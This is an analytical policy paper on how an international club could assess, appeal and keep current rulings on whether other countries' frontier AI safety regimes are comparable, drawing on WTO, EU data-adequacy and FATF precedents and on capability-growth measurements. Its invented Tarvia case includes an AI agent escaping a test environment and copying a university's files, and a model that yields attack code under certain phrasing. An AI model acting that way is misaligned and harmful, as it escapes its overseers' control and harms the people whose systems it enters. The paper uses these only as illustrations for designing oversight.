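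### Rules for AI sold as a service

The shrimp case concerned goods. A company that sells access to a model running on its own servers supplies a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A robot with a model installed is a good. It is unsettled whether a model file that a customer downloads is a good or a service.

Article VII of GATS lets a government recognise licences or certificates from one country without recognising everyone's. If it does so through an agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join. If it acts alone, it must give other members a chance to show that their own licences or requirements deserve the same treatment. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries or to disguise a trade barrier. Other members therefore have a right to make their case, but they aren't guaranteed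 recognition. Article VII was written with the licensing of individual suppliers in mind, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a ruling on an entire national regime.

Article VI is more useful to a developer because it requires governments to provide courts or other procedures that can promptly review administrative decisions affecting trade in services when a service supplier requests it. If the importing state provides no such review, only another government can complain to the WTO.

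Many other GATS duties apply only to services that a government has promised to open. Most of those promises date from the 1990s and do not mention AI, so a dispute might begin with an argument over whether a chatbot counts as a computer service. Antigua and Barbuda won a similar argument against the United States over online gambling in 2005, when the Appellate Body held that the American promise to open "other recreational services" included gambling.

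That case also tested the GATS exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life or health, provided that the government applies them without arbitrary discrimination. "Necessary" is a stricter test than the shrimp ban had to meet, since a complainant can point to a less restrictive measure that would work as well. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found that it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies offering online bets on horse races. A state importing AI would likewise struggle to defend a ban on foreign developers if it didn't also ban domestic ones with equally weak safeguards.

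An importing state might instead invoke national security. GATS lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war, another emergency in international relations, or the supply of services to armed forces. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether this exception applies. WTO panels interpreting similar wording for goods disagreed in 2019 and 2022, and held that they can check whether such an emergency exists. A state could more easily defend refusing a military adversary's AI regime than an ally's, unless the ally's models were already causing an international crisis.

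### A court of appeal with no judges

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments until too few judges remained. Panels still rule on disputes, but a losing government can keep a panel's report from becoming binding by lodging an appeal that nobody can hear.

Some members created a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised to send appeals in disputes between themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. The EU, China, Canada, Australia and Brazil were among the first participants. Japan joined in 2023 and the UK in 2025, but the United States and India had not joined by 2025. China could therefore take a complaint about a European refusal to a binding appeal, while an EU complaint about an American refusal might stop at the panel.

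Even if a small country wins, it may have little power to make a large one comply. After years without a settlement in the gambling case, the WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. That amount gave an economy as large as the United States little reason to change a law. Club members could put the promise to accept arbitration in the club's treaty and extend it to any outside country that applies for a ruling.

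### Can anyone sue a secretariat?

National courts usually cannot hear cases against international organisations, because governments grant them immunity to stop any one member's courts from controlling them. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court held, in a case Indian villagers brought against the World Bank's private lending arm, that some organisations have only the more limited immunity of foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity. That decision would be of little help to a developer contesting a ruling on a country's AI laws, since such a ruling is hardly commercial.

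The developer could instead sue the government that closed its market. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a United Nations committee had listed as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that the EU had to respect Kadi's rights when it carried out the UN's decision, and that nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. It did not claim power over the UN itself. The next year the UN created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

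A club whose members enforced a secretariat's rulings through national law would face similar lawsuits. If 12 members closed their markets, courts in all 12 could hear challenges to the same refusal, and they might disagree. A joint review panel would reduce that risk, because national judges have more reason to respect an organisation's immunity if it offers complainants a fair alternative to court. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether such an alternative existed in a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency.

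The panel should hear challenges from companies as well as states. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can directly challenge a binding decision of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), even though the board addresses such decisions to national regulators. National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) explains that a company previously had to sue the national regulator and hope the national court would refer the question to the Court of Justice. A ruling on a country's AI regime would affect any one developer less directly than a decision about that company, so a club could not rely on judges to extend the principle to such rulings.

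### Disputes in peer review and testing

Peer reviews settle most disagreements before a report is adopted. In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, an assessed state has no separate court or panel to appeal to afterwards. At the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, reviewers from outside the assessment team also check a draft's quality and its consistency with other reports. Members then debate the disputed grades. Under the rules for the round that began in 2014, the FATF could also reconsider an adopted report before publication, but only if at least two governments or organisations raised a serious problem.

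The FATF's peer review gives a government several chances to correct a mistake, but the members who hear its complaint also adopt the report. A bank that loses business because its country is on the grey list cannot appeal to the FATF. An AI club that used peer review would therefore need a separate body to hear complaints from developers, and probably from outside countries too.

The AI institutes have not issued any comparability ruling that anyone could appeal. A country or developer that dislikes a test result can publish a reply or ask for another test. Suing is harder, because courts normally review only decisions with legal consequences, and a test report does not open or close a market by itself. DeepSeek would probably have faced this obstacle had it challenged CAISI's 2025 report on its models in an American court. If a ministry relied on such a report when refusing to recognize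 a regime as comparable, a court could examine the report as part of the ministry's decision.

### A minimum set of rights

The cases suggest six rules that would suit any of the four adjudicators:

1. The adjudicator publishes its test before anyone applies, and accepts different laws that give equal safety.
2. It sends the assessed state a draft with the evidence, and lets developers, users and safety groups comment.
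3. It gives written reasons for approvals as well as refusals.
4. A reviewer who took no part in the ruling can set it aside, and can order a new one by a fixed date.
5. A replacement ruling does not end a challenge if it may repeat the same fault.
6. The law states in advance whether access continues during a challenge.

A sensible default would be to leave access unchanged while a ruling is under review. A new applicant would wait, and a country losing its approval would keep access unless the adjudicator showed the reviewer that there was an urgent danger. The settlement over Philippine crab had a similar effect, but lawyers negotiated it after the refusal, and the conservation groups had no part in it.

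A reviewer with the right experts should be able to decide factual questions afresh, such as whether a regulator inspected a laboratory or whether a model failed a test. How much risk the club will accept is a political choice, so the reviewer should check only that the adjudicator applied the published limit. The reviewer could then correct a ruling based on a misread test but could not rewrite the club's policy.

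### Evidence that nobody can publish

Suppose an adjudicator refuses to recognise a country's safety regime as comparable because testers got a model approved under it to give useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 12 of 40 attempts. Publishing the prompts could teach other people how to get the same help, and the developer could train the model to refuse those prompts without making it safer in general. But if the country sees none of the evidence, it cannot tell whether the testers used the right version of the model or mistook harmless textbook biology for dangerous help.

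Courts have dealt with secret evidence in security cases. In 2014 an American appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a US Navy site, should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can examine secret evidence for someone who may not see it, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. In its second Kadi judgment, in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice said that judges must be able to check the facts behind a sanctions listing. If the authorities withhold evidence even from the court, the judges have to decide without it.

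A reviewer of an AI safety ruling could combine these methods. The assessed state would be told the model version, the type of dangerous help, the number of attempts and the pass mark. A cleared biologist could read the full answers on its behalf. An institute acceptable to both sides could then rerun the test with new prompts and report only how many attempts produced dangerous help. The reviewer would need the power to appoint an institute if the two sides could not agree on one.

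Secret intelligence is harder to handle, because the government that supplied it may forbid the adjudicator to show it to any reviewer. In that case, the adjudicator should have to rule without it. Some dangerous regimes might win approval as a result, but otherwise any government with an intelligence service could block a rival's developers by making a claim that nobody could check.

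## Can rulings keep pace with frontier AI?

An appeal can correct a ruling that was wrong from the start, but even a sound ruling can become outdated as developers release stronger models and governments change their laws. Most existing procedures take long enough for both to happen before the adjudicator decides.

### Years for a country, weeks for a model

Adjudicators in other fields usually take one to five years to judge a country, while testers can examine one AI model in weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, typically needs at least one to two weeks for its standard test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. CAISI, the American institute, published its report on DeepSeek about six weeks after DeepSeek released the newest model the report covered.

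| Procedure | From opening to decision | From decision to next review |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Japan | 2 years (January 2017 to January 2019) | 4 years 2 months |
| EU data protection, South Korea | Almost 5 years (January 2017 to December 2021) | 3 years planned |
| EU data protection, UK | About 17 months (early 2020 to June 2021) | 4 years, then a six-month extension |
| EU data protection, United States | 3 years (July 2020 to July 2023) | 15 months |
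| US fisheries findings | 3 years 9 months (November 2021 to August 2025) | Up to 4 years |
| FATF evaluation | Up to about 18 months | About 10 years for the United States (2006 to 2016); 6 years planned in the new round |
| Global Forum's first overall ratings | 3 years 8 months (March 2010 to November 2013) | New round from 2016 |
| CAISI's report on DeepSeek | About 6 weeks | None fixed |
| METR's standard test of one model | At least 1 to 2 weeks | None fixed |

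The starting points differ. For Japan and South Korea, the count begins when the European Commission named them as priorities for talks. For the United States, it begins when the Court of Justice struck down the previous approval, and for the fisheries, it begins at the application deadline.

In all four data protection cases, the Commission took only four to seven months to go from a published draft to a final decision. Much of the remaining time was spent negotiating and waiting for the other government to change its rules. South Korea, for instance, first had to make its privacy regulator independent, which it did in 2020. An AI club could hire more assessors, but that would not speed up a foreign parliament, and some of the delay would produce better law.

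Reviews also run late. The GDPR required the Commission to report on its older adequacy decisions by May 2020, but it did not publish its results for the eleven countries and territories until January 2024. By then, its decision on Switzerland was more than 23 years old.

### How far models move in 24 months

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR measures by paying people to do the tasks, or estimates. METR runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person.

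In January, METR (2026) estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a similar measure to hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and that two newer models had then clearly exceeded the faster trend. METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a new doubling time of 3.6 months.

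The growth during an assessment follows from a short formula:

growth factor = 2^(length of assessment ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that the best model can handle doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a 24-month assessment, a 64-fold increase. A limit of 15 minutes at the start would become 16 hours by the end. Other estimates of the doubling time give very different factors.

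| Estimate of doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, hacking, November 2025) | 8 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 13 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking, February 2026) | 34 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 48 times |
| 4 months (round figure) | 64 times |
| 3.6 months (Faisal, November 2026) | About 100 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | About 295 times |

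Even a small error in the doubling time matters, because doublings compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. But an error of up to 10% in a four-month doubling time could put the factor of 64 anywhere between 44 and 102.

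The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR warns that its January task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models fail too few of the tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that even for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR added longer tasks in November, but its report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

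### Does a factor of 64 make a ruling worthless?

A horizon that is 64 times longer does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure also mostly covers software work. In another January post, METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

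Progress on everyday work looks slower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents improved from a 23% success rate in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He is probably right that tidy tasks make the models look more capable than they are. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is still fast compared with an assessment that takes two years.

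Growth in AI capabilities matters to a ruling if models pass a threshold that the assessors assumed they were below. Suppose a harmful project would take an expert 40 hours, and the best model in the assessed country has a time horizon of 10 hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours after eight months, with 16 months of a 24-month assessment left. If the project would take an expert ten years, the same growth might not affect the ruling.

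Test results also go out of date sooner than the other parts of a ruling, because each applies to one version of one model. After AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received a newer version under the same name. The newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A ruling that relied on the earlier result would have been out of date even though no new product had gone on sale.

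A regulator's tests become outdated almost as quickly. METR introduced its January tasks at the end of that month and posted the warning about them on 8 May, just over three months later. AISI has to limit how much text a model may process in each hacking task, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A foreign regulator with good tests in 2026 could therefore be approving models in 2028 with tests that have become useless.

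The regulator's staff and habits should last longer. An assessor could check how soon the regulator noticed that models were passing all its tests, and how long it then took to introduce harder ones. That record would be a better guide to the next two years than the regulator's latest scores.

Findings about legal powers stay valid longest, because a power to stop a release does not weaken when models improve. But stronger models can make an old gap in the law more serious. A statute that requires tests only before a model goes on sale does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, which mattered less when those models could do little. METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto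 freno a la IA* (2026). If the law had not changed, an adjudicator could rely on a two-year-old finding that a regulator has the power to enter a laboratory, but not on an equally old finding that nothing in the laboratory was dangerous.

### When governments change the rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act. The start date for duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for duties on AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. A foreign government that had approved the EU's regime in June because of the hiring rules would have relied on duties that no company had to meet for another year and a half.

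The postponement left in place the separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so a ruling that covered only frontier AI would have remained valid. Narrow rulings are also preferable because they depend on fewer laws.

American policy moved faster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process that would allow models to be released only after they had been proven safe. The executive order in June instead created a voluntary framework under which companies may give the government early access. An assessor drafting a ruling in May might have expected compulsory review. By mid-June, the same assessor would have had to explain both the voluntary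 framework and the export controls on Anthropic's models.

Companies can leave a voluntary system without any change in law, so an assessor would also have to keep checking which developers still give access and to which models.

State laws add another uncertainty. Illinois recently approved a law that requires outside evaluation of frontier developers, whereas lawmakers in California and New York removed that requirement from their bills before passing them. The administration wants a light federal law that would override state ones. If a club approved the United States because of the Illinois requirement, Congress could remove the basis for that approval by passing such a law.

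Adjudicators can at least see most changes of law, because governments publish them. A club could require an approved country to report any material change within one month, compared with the three months the global minimum tax allows. If the country failed to report a change, the club could suspend the presumption that its regime is still comparable.

### Who could keep a ruling current

To keep rulings current, adjudicators could use expiry dates, provisional approval, reassessment after a triggering event, continuous monitoring and emergency suspension. Each needs a different kind of staff or authority, so few adjudicators could use all of them.

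| Remedy | Importing state | Secretariat | Peer review | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes, by statute | Yes, under the club's treaty | Yes, but with much shorter rounds than the OECD's | Only for its own test results |
| Provisional approval | Yes | Yes, if members delegate the power | Slowly, because members must agree | No, but it can run the first tests |
| Reassessment after a trigger | Yes | Yes, and it can collect incident reports for every member | Yes, after the next meeting | Can detect a new ability, but not reopen a ruling |
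| Continuous monitoring | Only a large one | Yes | Poorly, because examiners have other jobs | Models only |
| Emergency suspension | Yes, within days | Only if members delegate the power | Not without a standing panel | Can only warn |

### Expiry dates and provisional approval

An expiry date makes the assessed state show again that its regime works, but the assessment has to be repeated each time. A club that approved 20 countries for two years each would have to finish ten renewals a year. If each renewal took two years, the staff would have to start a country's next renewal as soon as they finished the last.

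Deadlines also give the adjudicator bargaining power, as they did when the EU recognised Swiss stock exchanges for one year. Adjudicators sometimes miss them. The EU's data adequacy findings on the UK were due to lapse in June 2025, but the Commission extended them by six months because the UK Parliament was still working on a new data law.

Different parts of a ruling could have different expiry dates. Model test results might be valid for six months, findings on staff and enforcement for two years, and findings on courts and legal powers for five. With three important models in each of 20 countries, a club would need to run 120 tests a year. If each test took a team two weeks, the tests would occupy five teams full-time. That is a lot of work, but much less than reassessing 20 whole regimes every six months.

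Provisional approval gives developers access before the first ruling, while the full assessment continues, much as tax laws gain transitional status under the global minimum tax. An AI club would need tighter limits. It could admit only models no more capable than those it had already tested, and end access after a year unless the assessors had finished. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to start with light tests and go deeper if these find signs of a problem. The same approach would suit a provisional ruling, although light tests will miss some dangers.

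By the time a year's provisional approval ends, hospitals and software firms may depend on the approved models, so officials who find a serious fault will be under pressure to overlook it. A club could reduce the pressure by keeping these models out of essential services until they have full approval.

### Incidents and capability thresholds

A review on a fixed date may come too late or be unnecessary. An adjudicator could instead reopen rulings in response to events. Serious incidents are a natural trigger, and some laws already require developers to report them. CSIS noted that New York's law gives developers 72 hours, while California's law and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on severity. A club could ask regulators to pass on these reports immediately.

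To avoid penalising countries whose developers report honestly, the club could make the first reassessment short if the regulator reported the incident promptly and had already acted. A failure revealed by a journalist or whistleblower should lead to a full reassessment.

A capability threshold could prompt a reassessment before any harm occurs, but someone has to measure the capability. Suppose a club will reopen a ruling once a country's best model has a 24-hour time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, would not have met that threshold, although its true horizon could have been well above it. Using the top of the confidence interval would be safer but would cause many false alarms. The club would also need more than one tester, because METR does not promise to test every important model. At the start of September, METR listed no horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had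 tested by May.

A concrete achievement may be easier to agree on than a number of hours as the trigger for reviewing rulings. On 1 December 2026, two models had just solved the hardest simulated attack that AISI had built, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A club could name such an achievement in advance and reopen the relevant part of its rulings when any model managed it. It could then give a short review to countries whose developers were far behind and a thorough review to the leading countries.

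### Watching all the time

Continuous monitoring would catch slow decline that produces no incident, such as the loss of a regulator's best testers. The GDPR requires the European Commission to monitor the countries it has approved. An AI club could ask each approved regulator for quarterly figures on releases reviewed, releases delayed, inspections made and posts left vacant. Assigning two analysts to each of 20 countries would require 40 staff, not counting anyone who tests models. Regulators would also learn which figures the analysts cared about, so the analysts would need to check some of the underlying files.

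Observers inside a developer would learn more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before METR published its findings in November 2026. Anthropic has also said it will give six METR staff access much like its own employees'. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae.

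A foreign adjudicator would be even less likely to get such access, because companies decide who gets in. The adjudicator could instead ask the home regulator to place observers in the laboratory, and then interview them. Observers who stay for years may become reluctant to annoy their hosts, so the regulator would have to rotate them, and each newcomer would need months to understand the laboratory.

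### Suspend first, hear the case soon after

Some dangers require action before a reassessment. European aviation officials suspended Pakistan International Airlines within days of the licence scandal and examined Pakistan's regulator later. The GDPR similarly lets the Commission suspend an adequacy decision immediately on urgent grounds, without first asking the committee of member states. The Commission must put the suspension to the committee within 14 days and repeal it if the committee votes against it. Otherwise the suspension can last up to six months.

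An AI club could copy those time limits and give the assessed state a hearing within the same 14 days. The official who ordered the suspension should have to name the event that prompted it and the models it covers. Without such a rule, an importing state could call a trade dispute an emergency and shut out foreign developers for half a year.

Even a justified suspension would hurt users, much as the overnight loss of two models hurt Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A club could limit most suspensions to new releases and leave existing services running. But if the dangerous model was already on sale, the club might first order developers to switch off one ability, such as writing attack code, before it closed the whole service. A suspension cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

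A body that suspends access also needs to be able to meet quickly. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery normally meets four times a year, so an emergency just after one meeting could wait almost three months for the next. If the leading models' horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about two-thirds in that time. A peer review group that wanted the power to suspend access would have to delegate it to a few members who could decide by telephone, and let the full group overrule them later.

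## How could the work be divided among the four?

Two bodies already share a ruling when a few members suspend access and the full group reviews the suspension later. A club could divide the rest of the work too, by giving each of the five jobs (setting the test, gathering evidence, judging, deciding the consequence and reviewing the result) to the body best placed to do it. It would have few examples in AI to copy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes research that coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found that their functions differed only slightly.

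### Which body suits which job

Member governments should set the test, because it determines how much danger their citizens will accept. The institutes can advise them on which limits a tester can measure.

No single body can gather all the evidence. Institutes can test models, while peer examiners who have run a regulator can read another regulator's files and question its staff. A secretariat's lawyers can start with public documents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) drew on such documents to compare 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement or ranking of any country. Public documents may show that a reporting channel exists, but they seldom show whether anyone uses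 it.

Many governments already separate testing from decisions, though perhaps not by design. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on its own results. That is a weakness in a domestic regulator, but it would suit a body that only supplies evidence to a club. They also found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that only the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Most of these importers would therefore have to rely on a shared test.

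A secretariat is well placed to apply the test, because its staff see every case and can notice when they treat similar regimes differently. Importing states should decide the consequence, since they control the border and answer to the people at risk. A panel that took no part in the earlier work should hear appeals.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper about scientific research run by AI systems, gives a general reason for this separation: combining different functions can create conflicting incentives and distort decisions. It also raises the question of whether separating them would undermine coordination, and a club would face the same problem.

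The table compares this division of work with two simpler designs.

| Job | Importers alone | Secretariat and vote | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | Each importer, under shared minimum procedures | Member governments | Member governments |
| Gathering evidence | Each importer | Secretariat | Institutes and peer examiners |
| Judging | Each importer | Secretariat recommends, members vote | Secretariat recommends, each importer decides |
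| Deciding the consequence | Each importer | The members' vote, which binds them all | Each importer |
| Reviewing the result | Each importer's courts | No outside body | Independent panel |

In the divided design, each importing state still judges comparability, but it must publish its reasons if it departs from the secretariat's recommendation. EU banking supervision has a similar rule. When the European Banking Authority issues guidelines, each national supervisor has two months to say whether it will comply and, if not, why.

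### An invented case

Tarvia, an imaginary country, has a strict AI statute. Developers must test every frontier model before releasing it or using it internally, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator has 15 staff, four of whom can test models. It has cleared six models from the country's only frontier developer, repeating the developer's tests on two and accepting the developer's results for the other four. Nobody has noticed that one of those four will write working attack code if a user phrases the request in a certain way.

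On 10 January 2028 one of the developer's agents escapes from a test environment and copies files from a university in a club country. The developer reports this within two days, and the regulator stops the training run the next day. Five weeks later the regulator lets the run resume without checking the repair, because its testers are busy.

Tarvia then applies to a club of 12 members. A sound ruling would probably admit the five safe models, keep out the faulty one, and delay more capable models until the regulator had more testers.

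All the durations below are assumptions. Each design allows five months for gathering evidence, so the differences come from the other steps.

| Step | Importers alone | Secretariat and vote | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvia applies | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Club appoints examiners and institutes | No such step | No such step | 1 April 2028 |
| Evidence complete | 1 August 2028 | 1 August 2028 | 1 September 2028 |
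| Tarvia receives a draft | 1 September 2028 | 1 September 2028 | 1 October 2028 |
| Tarvia replies | 1 October 2028 | 1 October 2028 | 1 November 2028 |
| Secretariat makes its recommendation | No such step | 1 November 2028 | 1 December 2028 |
| Decision | 1 December 2028 for large importers, 1 March 2029 for small ones | 15 December 2028 | 1 February 2029 |
| Result of a challenge | 1 June 2030, in one importer's courts | No appeal, but Tarvia can reapply from 15 December 2029 | 1 June 2029 |

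### Twelve importers, several answers

If importers decide alone, Tarvia sends the same form to all 12. Under the shared procedures, each importer must publish its test, show Tarvia a draft and give reasons, but the importers can still reach different conclusions.

Three importers could all follow the procedure and only one of them reach a sound result. Suppose the first has a strong institute, which tests all six models and finds the faulty one, so the importer admits the other five. The second has a developer that competes with Tarvia's, and it refuses all six because of the January break-in. The third has no evaluators, so its officials read the strict statute and admit all six.

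The importing states might not even agree on whether the break-in was a serious incident. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who found that California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act define the relevant harms differently.

Separate assessments would also burden the regulator, which already has too few people to check a repair. If each of the 12 importers needed 30 working days of staff time, together they would need 360. The regulator has 15 employees who each work 220 days a year, or 3,300 days in total, so answering importers' questions would take about 11% of its staff time.

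The rival developer could influence the second importer, and hospitals that want the models could influence the third. Tarvia's government could also offer each importer a separate favour. Each importer's courts could correct its ruling, but a court victory in one country would not change the result in the other 11. However, the third importer's mistake opens only its own market to the faulty model.

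### One assessment and one vote

A secretariat asks the regulator for information once. Even if its review is twice as thorough as a single importer's, it takes 60 days of the regulator's time instead of 360, and Tarvia gets one answer.

But a mistake would spread further. Suppose the secretariat's staff have time to retest only two models and miss the faulty one. They recommend admitting all six if the regulator hires more testers, and the members agree. The faulty model enters 12 markets on 15 December, and no member is likely to look for a fault the secretariat missed.

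Even if the staff had found the fault, the governments might have ignored it, because the voting rule determines how much a recommendation counts. A manager could also soften the recommendation before the governments saw it. Once the governments had voted, only they could change the result for the whole club, though Tarvia's developer could sue in individual members' courts.

### The divided design at work

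On 1 April the club appoints four examiners from two institutes and two member countries, one of which has no frontier developer. They visit that month and read the regulator's files. They find that the regulator never ran its own tests on four of the six models, and that nobody checked the repair after the break-in.

The examiners should go first because what they learn can improve the institutes' tests. If the institutes chose three of the six models at random, they would have a 50% chance of including the faulty one. If they chose three of the four that the regulator had not tested, the chance would be 75%. Testing all four would be better still, because it would be certain to include the faulty model. If each test takes a team two weeks, two institutes would need 16 team-weeks to test four models, compared with 12 for three.

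Suppose both institutes test all four models and find the fault. On 1 December the secretariat recommends admitting the other five. It also advises importers not to accept anything more capable until the regulator has hired or borrowed six testers and checked the repair.

By 1 February nine importers have followed this advice. One refuses all six models because of the break-in, and has to explain why the break-in matters more than the regulator's order to stop the run. Two admit all six because their hospitals want them. They have to explain how their hospitals' needs make the faulty model safe, which will be difficult.

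Tarvia challenges the refusal, and a safety group challenges the two lenient rulings. The panel might send back the lenient rulings but uphold the refusal if the refusing importer had correctly applied the club's published risk limit.

Dividing the work creates its own errors. The examiners and the institutes might each assume that the other would check the repair. An examiner might protect an ally, and Tarvia's developer might withhold a model. But the secretariat receives evidence from several sources, so anyone who wanted to hide the fault would have to mislead both institutes or persuade the secretariat to ignore a published result. Pressuring the importers would be more effective, because they make the decision.

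### What governments have already agreed

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026. According to *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, their statement as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. They will also hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, two measures that would be especially useful to a club.

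The partnership could therefore contribute to the first two jobs, since a common standard would give the two institutes something to test against and exchanges could train future examiners. However, neither government promised to recognise the other's regime or to judge a third country's.

The agreement's plan for sharing sensitive reports would suit a club less well. Britain and Canada intend to share them through channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Those channels may work well for urgent warnings, but evidence sent through them could be hard to show to a panel or to an outside country such as Tarvia. If the club were assessing the United States, the evidence would also pass through an alliance that the United States belongs to.

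Australia has similar agreements with both countries. Under a memorandum described in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British and Australian institutes share information on frontier capabilities and research findings. The Australian government also agreed with Canada to exchange methods, tools and evaluations. The three institutes could therefore test the same model separately and compare results, practising the most important part of the divided design without waiting for a club. Germany might join them, since it has agreed to work with the UK on testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

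The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatories to the November agreement, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which is more than the first press accounts suggested. They recognised that the institute network can help make evaluation results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also saw value in classifying incidents in the same way, which would help importers agree on what happened in Tarvia. The signatories left oversight to national authorities, which may set safety standards or recognise existing ones. A government could use that wording to accept a club's standard and still make its own decision.

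Two proposals published that month also support parts of a divided system. The World Internet Conference's report recommends dividing responsibilities according to who controls a system, who has the information and who can respond. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes continuous assessment of how well countries comply with global AI rules, along with hearings and a way for countries to recognise one another's standards. It takes the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews as one model, and would link violations to a country's international reputation. A club would need more careful hearings because it would link violations to market access.

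Accredited private laboratories might eventually supplement the institutes. In other industries, international accreditation networks help buyers and regulators trust certificates issued abroad, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that governments and industry still have to extend these networks to AI.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Critics could fairly say that dividing the work would give everyone an excuse. If the faulty model entered a market and helped criminals attack a hospital, the institute could say that it had tested only what the club requested. The examiners could say that they were not model testers, the secretariat could say that it had only given advice, and the minister could say that she had followed that advice. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, AI governance already has plenty of principles but no clear answer to who is responsible for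 making them work.

The club could make one named person responsible for each error. The head of an institute would answer for a bad test, and the lead examiner for a file the team overlooked. A senior assessor at the secretariat would sign a list showing who investigated each question the test raises, including who checked the repair. The importing state's minister would answer to voters for the whole decision.

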